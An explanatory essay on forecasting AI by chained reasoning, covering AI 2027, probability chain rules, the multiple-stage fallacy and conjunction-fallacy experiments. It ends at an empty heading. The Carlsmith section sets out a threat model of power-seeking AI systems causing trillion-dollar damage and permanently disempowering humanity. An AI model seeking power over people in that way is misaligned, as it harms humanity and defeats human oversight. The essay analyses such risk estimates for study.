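# Forecasting AI by step-by-step reasoning, and how well such forecasts have done

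## What step-by-step forecasting of AI is

Step-by-step forecasting means predicting where a technology will go by working out what will probably happen next, assuming it does, then working out what would follow, and so on. The result is a dated sequence of events, often told as a story. The best-known examples in artificial intelligence (AI) come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) predicts events from 2022 to 2026 year by year. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he had since founded, published *AI 2027*, a much longer scenario in which AI systems surpass humans at every task before the end of 2027.

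A good deal of the 2021 essay came true, and some readers now treat that as a reason to believe the later scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how much the essay's success should count in the scenario's favor. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered, adding that the scenario covers more technological transitions than the essay did. A more precise answer would require evidence about the method itself.

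### The method

Kokotajlo's instructions are to write a history of 2022 as if it had already happened, "condition on it", write a history of 2023, and repeat. In probability theory, conditioning on something means assuming it is true and asking how likely other things then become. The answer is a conditional probability. So the essay's account of 2023 is Kokotajlo's best guess about that year in a world where his history of 2022 came true, and its account of 2026 rests on four earlier years of guesses. Each inference from one predicted development to the next is a link.

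Kokotajlo reconstructed one three-step chain of reasoning for Collier. In 2021 the best-known language model was GPT-3, a program that predicts how a text will continue. Once a model predicts text well, the obvious next step is to train it further to write useful replies to a person, which makes it a chatbot. The second step is to train chatbots to write at length before answering, so that they make gradual progress on a problem and look things up along the way. The essay called this "notes to self"; the usual name now is chain of thought. The third step is to arrange for one copy of a model to hand work to another and for a further copy to check it. Kokotajlo called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and they correspond roughly to today's AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own.

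At each step he asked what people could do, and would want to do, with the technology they would have by then. This is first-principles reasoning, which means deriving what will happen from how a technology and its incentives work, without consulting similar past cases. The steps sound more obvious in a 2026 interview than in the essay, where the notes-to-self of 2024 still work much worse than people had hoped and tend to turn into gibberish.

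The chain also gives the order of events but not their dates. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". In practice, step-by-step forecasts borrow from other methods. For example, Kokotajlo estimated the size of future models by extending trends he had found in the work of Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster.

He also thinks a scenario should be written forwards in time. Most storytellers know the ending and arrange events to reach it, but real events aren't arranged to make a point. *AI 2027* was written forwards, first up to mid-2025, then through the next period, and so on to the end. The team then threw the draft away and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from over 100 readers. The scenario has two endings, and the more hopeful one departs from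 the rule because the team chose its outcome before the events leading to it. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they wrote that ending by asking what success would look like.

### How it differs from other forecasts

Most forecasters who track their accuracy make point forecasts, which give a probability or a value for one defined event or quantity by one date. An invented example is a 60% probability that the United States will restrict chip exports to China by the end of 2024. A point forecast can be right even if the forecaster is wrong about everything else. A story combines dozens of claims, and Kokotajlo grants that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims.

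Trend extrapolation continues a measured curve into the future. AI forecasters most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, developed the measure. Its researchers time human experts on software tasks, give AI systems the same tasks, and calculate the task length at which a system would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the stricter figure for 80%. A two-hour horizon means that the task takes a skilled human two hours, and the AI system may need far less time.

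*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from o3's release in April 2025 would have given a forecast of about five hours for February 2026. The actual figure was about 12 hours, according to METR data cited by the UK Government Office for Science in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The 2025 paper had said that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and a forecast based only on the faster recent growth would have come closer. METR (2026) estimated that its measurements could be off by a factor of about two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the system must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

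*AI 2027* relies on straight-line extrapolations of this kind for 2025 and 2026. From 2027 it forecasts faster progress than those lines imply, because it predicts that AI will have begun speeding up AI research. Step-by-step reasoning can predict and explain such a change in a trend, which extrapolation can't.

The size of that speed-up is the R&D uplift, the factor by which AI tools accelerate AI research and development. The authors call it the "AI R&D progress multiplier". With an uplift of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The uplift applies only to better algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, so an uplift of 1.5 would make overall progress only about 25% faster. Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Kokotajlo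 and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, imagine an AI that speeds up coding about a hundredfold and estimate an uplift of 5, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland begin it with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human, faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. They end it with a system vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their median estimate for its length was about one year, with very wide margins. The estimate is short because they expected AI to speed up the research. They guessed that humans working alone would most likely need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best human researcher. In their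 simulation, AI help sped up this work by a factor that grew from 5 to 25, which cut the time to about four months. They also conditioned the forecast on the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, the date in the story.

A forecaster who takes the outside view asks how often similar cases turned out a given way, and pays little attention to the details of the case at hand. Kokotajlo complained about economists who use this approach to rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened. He argued that the same rule would have led economists two hundred years ago to disbelieve everything that followed. Collier replied that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said that somebody still has to choose which past cases to compare, and that the choice is open to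 argument. Growth has never passed 10% a year, for example, but over the long run the growth rate has been rising.

Scenario planning is the easiest of these to confuse with step-by-step forecasting, because it too produces stories. The planner describes several different futures and tests a policy against each, without calling any of them likely, so the set isn't wrong if most of them fail to happen. For the first edition of its scenarios, the Government Office for Science picked five large uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and who would have access to it, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Its analysts removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition again has five futures, ranging from a slowdown to a takeoff, and explicitly excludes estimates of likelihood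 from its scope.

*AI 2027* is also labeled a "scenario", but its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to grade it as a forecast. It would not be fair to grade the group's 2026 successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in the same way. It looks similar, but its authors offer it as a recommendation about what governments should do. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that they give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

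### Why write a whole story

One reason Kokotajlo gives for writing a full story, even though it is almost sure to be wrong somewhere, is that writing exposes gaps in the writer's reasoning. The writer may find that a future that seemed plausible in outline has plot holes nobody can repair, or that each step towards a seemingly absurd future makes sense. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a gap the group found while drafting a later story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. A robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist, so the group went back and added a crash programme to build it. Lifland told Filan that the *AI 2027* team also tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but could not find realistic politics to support it.

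Writing a forecast as a story can also raise questions the forecaster would not otherwise have considered. Kokotajlo's imagined 2026 was full of chatbots, so he had to decide what they would say when users asked about the chatbots' feelings, and what answers companies would train them to give. He told Collier he thought of the question only because he had reached that part of the story.

Written scenarios also help people find where they disagree. People who argue about "fast" or "slow" takeoff may mean quite different things by the same word, and comparing two written scenarios lets them see where their views diverge. The AI Futures Project offered prizes for rival scenarios and invited critics to branch off from *AI 2027* where they thought it first went wrong.

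These benefits go to the people doing the thinking. A story could provide all of them and still predict badly, so they give a reader no particular reason to believe it. Kokotajlo doesn't claim otherwise. He calls the method a complement to ordinary forecasting "rather than a substitute", and in *What 2026 looks like* he wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his account.

According to Lifland, the authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the largest matters, such as the rough date, they wrote what they thought most likely. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, though their medians fell somewhat later. Elsewhere they filled in specifics they did not expect to be right. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the goals that the story's AI ends up with. They also did not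 always choose the most likely next event, since that makes a story too uneventful. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, "nothing extraordinary" is the best guess for each month, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. Readers have trouble telling these kinds of statement apart because a narrative has no natural place for probabilities, which the authors list as a drawback of the form.

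### What counts as success

A grader can judge whether a predicted event happened only if the prediction is specific enough to check. Kokotajlo concedes that what he wrote about new chip factories was too vague to judge properly. When the predictions are clear, a grader can calculate the hit rate, which is the share of judged predictions that came true. If a story states no probabilities, a grader can't measure its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

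Timing needs to be graded separately. The 2021 essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but the restrictions came in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists this error alongside the essay's successes. To grade the timing of a whole sequence of events, graders can use a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the forecast depicted. At a multiplier of 0.65, developments forecast to take twelve months actually take about eighteen and a half. This differs from R&D uplift, which compares research with and without AI.

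A forecaster can also predict the right event but the wrong cause. In the 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that companies would have capable agents by 2026 because they would train language models to play games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Agents did arrive, but companies had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. This error would hardly matter in a point forecast, but in a step-by-step forecast, later steps build on the cause as well as the event. So the essay also describes assistants in 2026 playing video games with their owners, which Kokotajlo lists among his misses.

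Some predictions deserve little credit even when they come true. In August 2021, it was safe to predict that GPT-3 would be obsolete by the end of 2022, but much less safe to predict export controls or written reasoning. Telling the difference requires looking at what informed people expected at the time, because almost everything seems predictable afterwards.

The last question is whether another method would have done better. Kokotajlo told Collier that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked" on AI, but he was comparing records from memory and has a stake in the result. Checking his claim requires rival forecasts of the same events, made at about the same time. In 2021 he proposed a version of this test, asking anyone who held the essay's errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from that year. That is a fair challenge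 to other people who write such stories, but it leaves out panels that give a probability for each event and analysts who extend a curve, and either approach may serve a reader better.

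## Probability theory: how added steps change the odds

A step-by-step forecast comes true in full only if every step holds. The exact rule for calculating that probability is the chain rule, which follows in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability.

### The chain rule

Write P(A) for the probability of an event A. The conditional probability of B given A is the share of the worlds containing A that also contain B:

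P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). To add a third event, C, treat "A and B" as a single event and repeat the step:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster pictures 1,000 equally likely futures. In 800 of them, some company builds a reliable coding agent by next year. In 600 of those 800, companies go on to use such agents for most of their programming, and in 450 of those 600, AI research speeds up noticeably. The conditional probabilities are 80%, 75% and 75%. The second is calculated only from the 800 futures with a coding agent. The product of the three is 45%, which matches the count of 450 futures in 1,000.

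Adding a link to a forecast lowers the probability of the whole, unless the new link is certain, because no factor can be larger than 1. Many people instead judge the longer forecast more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Five links at 80% each give a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵), and ten links at 90% give about 35%. For a ten-link forecast to have an even chance of coming true, each link needs a probability of about 93%. With twenty links, each needs nearly 97%.

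### Links with a common cause

The 33% figure is correct only if each link still has an 80% probability once all the earlier links have held. That probability is often higher, because the same underlying fact can help or hurt many links at once.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that training larger AI models will or won't keep producing better ones. If it does, each of the five steps in the forecast has a 95% chance of coming true. If it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. Each step on its own therefore has an 80% chance, the average of the two. The chance that all five come true is 77% in the first case and 12% in the second, which averages to about 44%.

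The chain rule gives the same 44% when the forecaster uses the correct conditional probabilities of 80%, 83%, 85%, 88% and 90%. They rise because each link that holds is evidence that the world is the favorable one. After four successes, the probability of the favorable world has risen from 50% to 82%. A forecaster who uses 80% for all five links ignores this evidence, and the error grows with the length of the chain. For ten links, the correct answer in this example is 31%, while raising 80% to the tenth power gives 11%.

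In the extreme case, one cause settles all five links, so they hold or fail together and the whole chain is as probable as a single link, at 80%. Dependence can also work against a forecast. If exactly one of the five links must fail, and each is equally likely to be the one, every link still has an 80% chance but the full story never happens. Something similar can happen when several predicted developments need the same scarce resource, as when a scenario has three companies each buying half of the world's advanced chips. So if a reader knows only that each of the five links is 80% likely, the probability of the whole story could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the links affect one another.

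### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people who multiply the probabilities of each step in a chain usually get a number that is far too low. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy when someone makes an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out the argument with an example from American politics.

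In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all of the early campaign, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the narrowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at or before the party convention. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying six chances of 50% gives 1 in 64, or a little under 2%.

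That outcome alone doesn't show that Silver reasoned badly, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and Arbital concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. Arbital's evidence against his reasoning comes from late March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 75%. If the markets were about right, Silver had misjudged what the world would look like once Trump had got that far.

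One of Silver's likely errors was using unconditional probabilities for the later stages. He seems to have pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already beaten most of his rivals, as the chain rule requires. The part of Silver's article reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) supports this reading. Silver wrote that if Trump got to a late stage, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him, because parties want reliable, electable candidates. But a Trump who had won the earlier stages would have done so against the party's wishes, which is a reason to doubt that the party could stop him. Silver certainly knew the difference between conditional and unconditional probabilities, but Arbital suggests that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through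 one.

Another error is reluctance to give high probabilities. If an event has an 80% chance and a forecaster splits it into two equally difficult stages, each stage needs a probability of about 89%. With four stages, each needs about 95%. A forecaster who is uneasy about going above 80% and gives each stage that figure will arrive at 64% with two stages and 41% with four, even though the event is the same. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this error. The markets' 75% for Trump corresponded to something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention, and those figures would have sounded reckless in 2015. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also get one by adding more stages.

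The remaining error is to count stages that aren't required. Silver's endgame included a convention fight that Trump would have to survive, but Trump won so many delegates that there wasn't one. When an outcome can come about by several routes, multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route gives the probability of that route only, and the forecaster has to add the probabilities of the others. The 2021 essay, for example, described a game-playing route to AI agents, but agents arrived without it.

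Silver explained his mistake somewhat differently in a long account published in May 2016, which Morris (2016) covered for *Fortune*. Morris recalls that Silver's team had also compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two weak candidates from an earlier race, so the six stages weren't the only source of their doubts. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, Silver says that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". He blamed the lack of a proper statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed on that point and argued that the data had favored Trump for a long time.

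These accounts are compatible with Yudkowsky's. Six stages at 70% give about 12%, in the middle of the range Silver later endorsed. If his estimate for each stage was 20 percentage points too low, his final answer was more than seven times too low, because multiplying the probabilities compounds the error.

### Should forecasters stop multiplying?

Yudkowsky rejects this style of reasoning. In the passage that Arbital quotes, he says that he has never used it and calls it "a doomed methodology" because even Silver couldn't make it work. One failure is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. If every stage is required and the conditional probabilities are correct, their product is also correct, however many stages there are. The three errors are all in what the forecaster puts into the calculation.

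Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher whose own use of the step-by-step method has attracted the same criticism, says that dropping it also has risks. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he points out that some outcomes really do depend on many things going a certain way, and that a forecaster who guesses the probability directly can overlook how many. So a bias in step-by-step estimates doesn't show that direct estimates are better.

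Arguments built from alternatives can go wrong in the opposite direction, by making an event look too likely. Someone who wants that result can list ten separate ways the event might happen and give each a modest-sounding 10%. If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. But if the right figure for each was 3%, the true chance is only 26%. People hesitate to give very low probabilities just as they hesitate to give very high ones, and here that raises the total. Adding the ten 10% figures would overstate the chance even more, giving 100%, because any outcome in which two or more of the ways occur would be counted more than once.

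A forecaster can check for both problems by splitting the same event into stages in different ways. Correct probabilities give the same answer with three stages as with six, and that answer adds up to 1 with a separate estimate of the chance that the event won't happen. If the answer changes with the number of stages, that number is affecting it more than the evidence is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

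Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate the probability that by 2070 AI systems seeking power over humans will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would involve. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

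He broke the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column gives the running product.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
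| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. His argument has the same structure as a story with a date for each event, but it has the advantage of giving each step a probability, so readers can see how much each one lowers the total. Most of the reduction comes from the third and fifth premises. On the third, Carlsmith thought it possible that developers would find ways to train most of the power-seeking out of their systems, and that ordinary testing would expose many of the failures before release. On the fifth, he saw a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control.

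The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five figures by 10 percentage points gives about 12%, and lowering them by the same amount gives about 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that even his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. In May 2022, a little over a year after finishing the report, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

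He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and discussed all three of its errors. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so he treated 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for the other routes. To test whether the number of premises mattered, he rewrote the argument with three. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He didn't claim much for this test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

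He also had a doubt that applies to every forecast of this type. The argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he had a background sense that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He tried to allow for this doubt when he chose his numbers, so they already reflect part of it.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low and worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of around one half, so n steps produce an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate falls between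 them.

Soares's own figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then tried the six-premise version, choosing numbers quickly, and got 69%. So the extra premises lowered his answer even though he was on guard against this effect. The 8-point drop is small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77%, however, and Soares takes the size of that gap as a sign that he and Carlsmith disagree about AI. The extra premises would lower the answer more for someone who gives middling probabilities. But Carlsmith's answer stayed at about 5% when he went from six premises to three, which is hard to explain if the six-premise format had produced that figure.

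Soares also criticized Carlsmith's check of restating the argument as a case for survival, in which humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of the premises is false. Soares replied that this is the same calculation in reverse. Catastrophe still requires every premise to be true, so middling probabilities will again make survival look likely. He thought a better check would be to list the things survival requires. His example had three requirements, which were at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival 22.5%.

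In his reply, Carlsmith objects that the example counts stages that aren't required. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The 22.5% holds only if survival requires all three conditions, and nobody can be certain that it does. The example is therefore more useful for showing how much the choice of structure matters than for estimating the risk.

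Carlsmith argued that some claims do consist of many separate conditions, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. The right way to judge such a claim is to break it into parts and multiply their probabilities. He thought overly specific forecasts of how a technology will develop over the next five years were often like this too, only less obviously. When one factor affects several steps, he would make it a separate premise. For example, if Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, the forecaster should have estimated the probability that he was a skilled campaigner, and then allowed for the chance that he would win without being one. The 44% in the example of the larger AI models was calculated the same way.

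Soares gave another reason to expect later steps to be more certain than they look. If a forecaster's first two steps come true, whatever led the forecaster to predict them was "probably onto something", so the remaining steps deserve more trust. Carlsmith agreed. He doubted that the difficulty of making AI safe has much to do with how soon powerful AI arrives, but a person could forecast both from the same understanding of AI, so getting one right would be a reason to trust the other. He also said he was considering a higher figure for his fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses control may overlap more than he had assumed. His original figure may therefore not have been fully conditioned on the fourth premise.

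The same reasoning applies to Collier's question to Kokotajlo about how much the success of the 2021 essay should count in favor of *AI 2027*. Early successes should raise confidence in later links to the extent that the same understanding produced both, but they are much weaker evidence for links that depend on something new, such as how governments will react to AI systems more capable than people.

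### How errors in timing add up

Errors in dates combine differently from probabilities. Suppose a forecast has four steps, each expected to take a year, and the estimate for each step has a typical error of 6 months. ("Typical error" here means the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared error.) If the errors are independent, their squares add up. Four times 36 is 144, and the square root of 144 is 12, so the final date has a typical error of 12 months. This is less than the 24 months you would get by adding the four errors, because an early finish in one step often partly offsets a delay in another.

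If one cause drives all four errors, they don't cancel out. For example, if computing power costs more than the forecaster assumed, every step that needs a lot of it takes longer, and the typical total error is four times 6 months, or 24 months. Real cases usually lie in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of steps, the typical total error is about 19 months.

A common cause therefore makes it more likely that every step will happen, but it also increases the error in the final date. In the earlier example it raised the chance of every step happening from 33% to 44%, and here it doubles the error in the date. AI forecasts are likely to show both effects, since almost every step depends on computing power, investment and the speed of research. The steps in *AI 2027* are even more closely connected, because each generation of AI systems helps to build the next. If the R&D uplift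 is smaller than forecast, every later stage of the takeoff takes longer.

This sort of slowdown delays each event in proportion to how far ahead it was forecast. At a pace multiplier of 0.8, meaning progress runs at 80% of the forecast speed, an event forecast for two years ahead arrives six months late, and one forecast for four years ahead arrives a year late. Graders have since measured this multiplier for *AI 2027*.

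Errors in timing are also lopsided. A step that should take a year can't finish more than a year early, but it can finish five years late. A scenario that uses the most likely duration for each step can therefore produce a timeline that is much too short. Suppose each of four steps has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 24. The most likely duration for each step is 6 months, so the scenario ends after two years. But all four steps will be that fast only 13% of the time, and the median for the whole sequence is five years. The lopsidedness also helps to explain how the scenario's writers could consider 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI while their medians fell later.

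A forecast can get the order of events right even when its dates are wrong. If one development requires another, no delay can reverse them. Nobody could have trained a chatbot to reason at length before there was a chatbot, so Kokotajlo's three-step chain from GPT-3 to agents would have kept its order even if each step had taken twice as long. A delay early in such a chain moves every later step by the same amount. Events that don't depend on each other can happen in any order. The American chip export controls could come two years earlier than the 2021 essay predicted because they didn't depend on any of the technical steps. A forecast therefore deserves more credit for getting the order right when more orders were possible.

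### When the story fails and the main claim holds

Readers can easily infer too much from an error in a long scenario. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will automate most AI research by some date, then writes a story around this claim with twenty further details, such as which company leads and when the public notices. Each detail has a 90% chance given the main claim and the other details. The probability that the whole story comes true is 0.7 × 0.9²⁰, or about 8.5%. There is a more than 91% chance that the story is wrong somewhere, even though its main claim is still 70% likely.

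The hit rate can still be high. If the main claim comes true, the forecaster should expect 18 of the 20 details to come true. Two graders could then correctly reach different verdicts on the same forecast. One who counts correct predictions would report a 90% success rate, while one who asks whether the world followed the story would probably have to say no.

This works only because the details depend on the main claim rather than the reverse. When a step leading to the main claim fails, the effect depends on how likely the claim is to come true in other ways. Suppose the main claim's 70% probability consists of 30% for the route in the story and 40% for all other routes. If the story's route fails, the probability of the main claim falls to 40/70, or 57%. If the other routes had only 5% between them, the main claim would start at 35%, and the same failure would cut it to 5/70, or 7%.

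## Experiments on how detailed stories affect judgement

Adding a step to a forecast can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people, including professional forecasters, mistakenly judge a forecast more probable when the right kind of step is added.

### A test at a forecasting congress

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts working for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.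 Both groups chose from nine answers, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The table gives the results and those of two similar problems. The analysts in Istanbul also judged the oil problem, and 245 students in British Columbia judged the flood problem. In each problem, one group saw only the outcome and the other saw the outcome with a cause.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
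|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. An invasion and a suspension can't both happen without a suspension happening, so the estimate for both (0.47%) should have been no higher than the estimate for a suspension (0.14%), but it was more than three times as high.

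The inconsistency was probably larger than that, because relations could also have broken down for reasons unrelated to Poland. Suppose a forecaster gives a suspension a 0.14% chance and thinks there is a one in four chance that a suspension would be accompanied by an invasion. The chance of both is then 0.035%, so an estimate of 0.47% is about thirteen times too high.

### Why a cause raises the estimate

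Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by suggesting that a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. It is much easier to picture the two superpowers breaking off relations after an invasion than for no particular reason. People also find it more natural to ask how likely an outcome would be given its cause than how likely both are to happen. The first probability is higher, and Tversky and Kahneman think it raises people's estimates of the second. They suggest that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption will think of high prices without being reminded.

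Tversky and Kahneman tested the role of the causal link with a problem about a Mr F., a man drawn at random from a health survey. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, because it includes the first, but 58% of the students chose it. In another version, the second option paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G. Mr G. was as likely as Mr F. to be over 55, but his age did nothing to explain Mr F.'s heart attack. Without the causal link, the share of students who made the error fell by about half, to 29%.

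Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked how likely the police were to find various things. Only 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the killing was "to prevent him from talking to the police". From problems like this, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a cause tends to raise the judged probability when the cause explains the event well, seems fairly likely itself, and would not have come to mind on its own.

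Those are also the qualities of a good step in a step-by-step forecast, and Kokotajlo wrote a full story partly to find such steps. But a reader who becomes more confident in a forecast because each event has a convincing cause may be making the same error as the analysts in Istanbul.

### Did the analysts make a mistake?

The analysts who were asked only about the suspension may have overlooked Poland, which the longer question mentioned, and so their average of 0.14% may have been too low. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows that the two averages are inconsistent but not which one is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman's general account allows for either error, or both, since it says that people may overestimate events that fit a good story and underestimate events that don't.

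This objection applies fully to the test in Istanbul, because its two groups saw different questions. It applies much less when the same person compares the two statements, because they can see the cause while judging both. It also applies to AI scenarios. A reader who had never considered that AI might speed up AI research could reasonably raise their estimate of a rapid takeoff after reading *AI 2027*, but they would still be wrong to think the full story more likely than a rapid takeoff by any route.

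The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected to tests with separate groups on different grounds. Nobody in them answers both questions, so no individual can be said to have contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, accept that no individual has made an error in such a test, but point out that by the same standard a medical trial couldn't show that one drug works better than another, since no patient takes both. The comparison is a good one. A test with separate groups can establish that people tend to answer the two questions inconsistently, though it leaves open whether the shorter question makes them forget something.

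Much of the remaining dispute is about a problem that describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. In one version, 142 students chose whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer broke no rule of probability. That reading depends on seeing the two options side by side. The analysts in Istanbul who judged the suspension alone had seen nothing about an invasion of Poland, so they had no reason to read it as a suspension without an invasion.

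People may also understand "probable" in a non-mathematical sense. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many read it as "plausible" or "a credible story". This would be sensible, since people assume that a questioner who describes Linda at length wants them to use the description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain the question to an imaginary foreigner who didn't know the word "probability". Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical ones.

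That is a small sample, and the students paraphrased the question after answering it, so some may have described how they reached their answer. Tversky and Kahneman had also found the error in a dice game that never mentioned probability. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and players won $25 if the sequence of colors they picked came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green at the start. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die but must be less likely. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose it.

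The dice game shows that the error can occur without the word "probability", but the game contained no story, so the objection still has some force against the Istanbul result. I expect it to have less force there than in the Linda problem, because the Istanbul participants forecast for a living and were choosing among percentages.

### Counting people instead of judging chances

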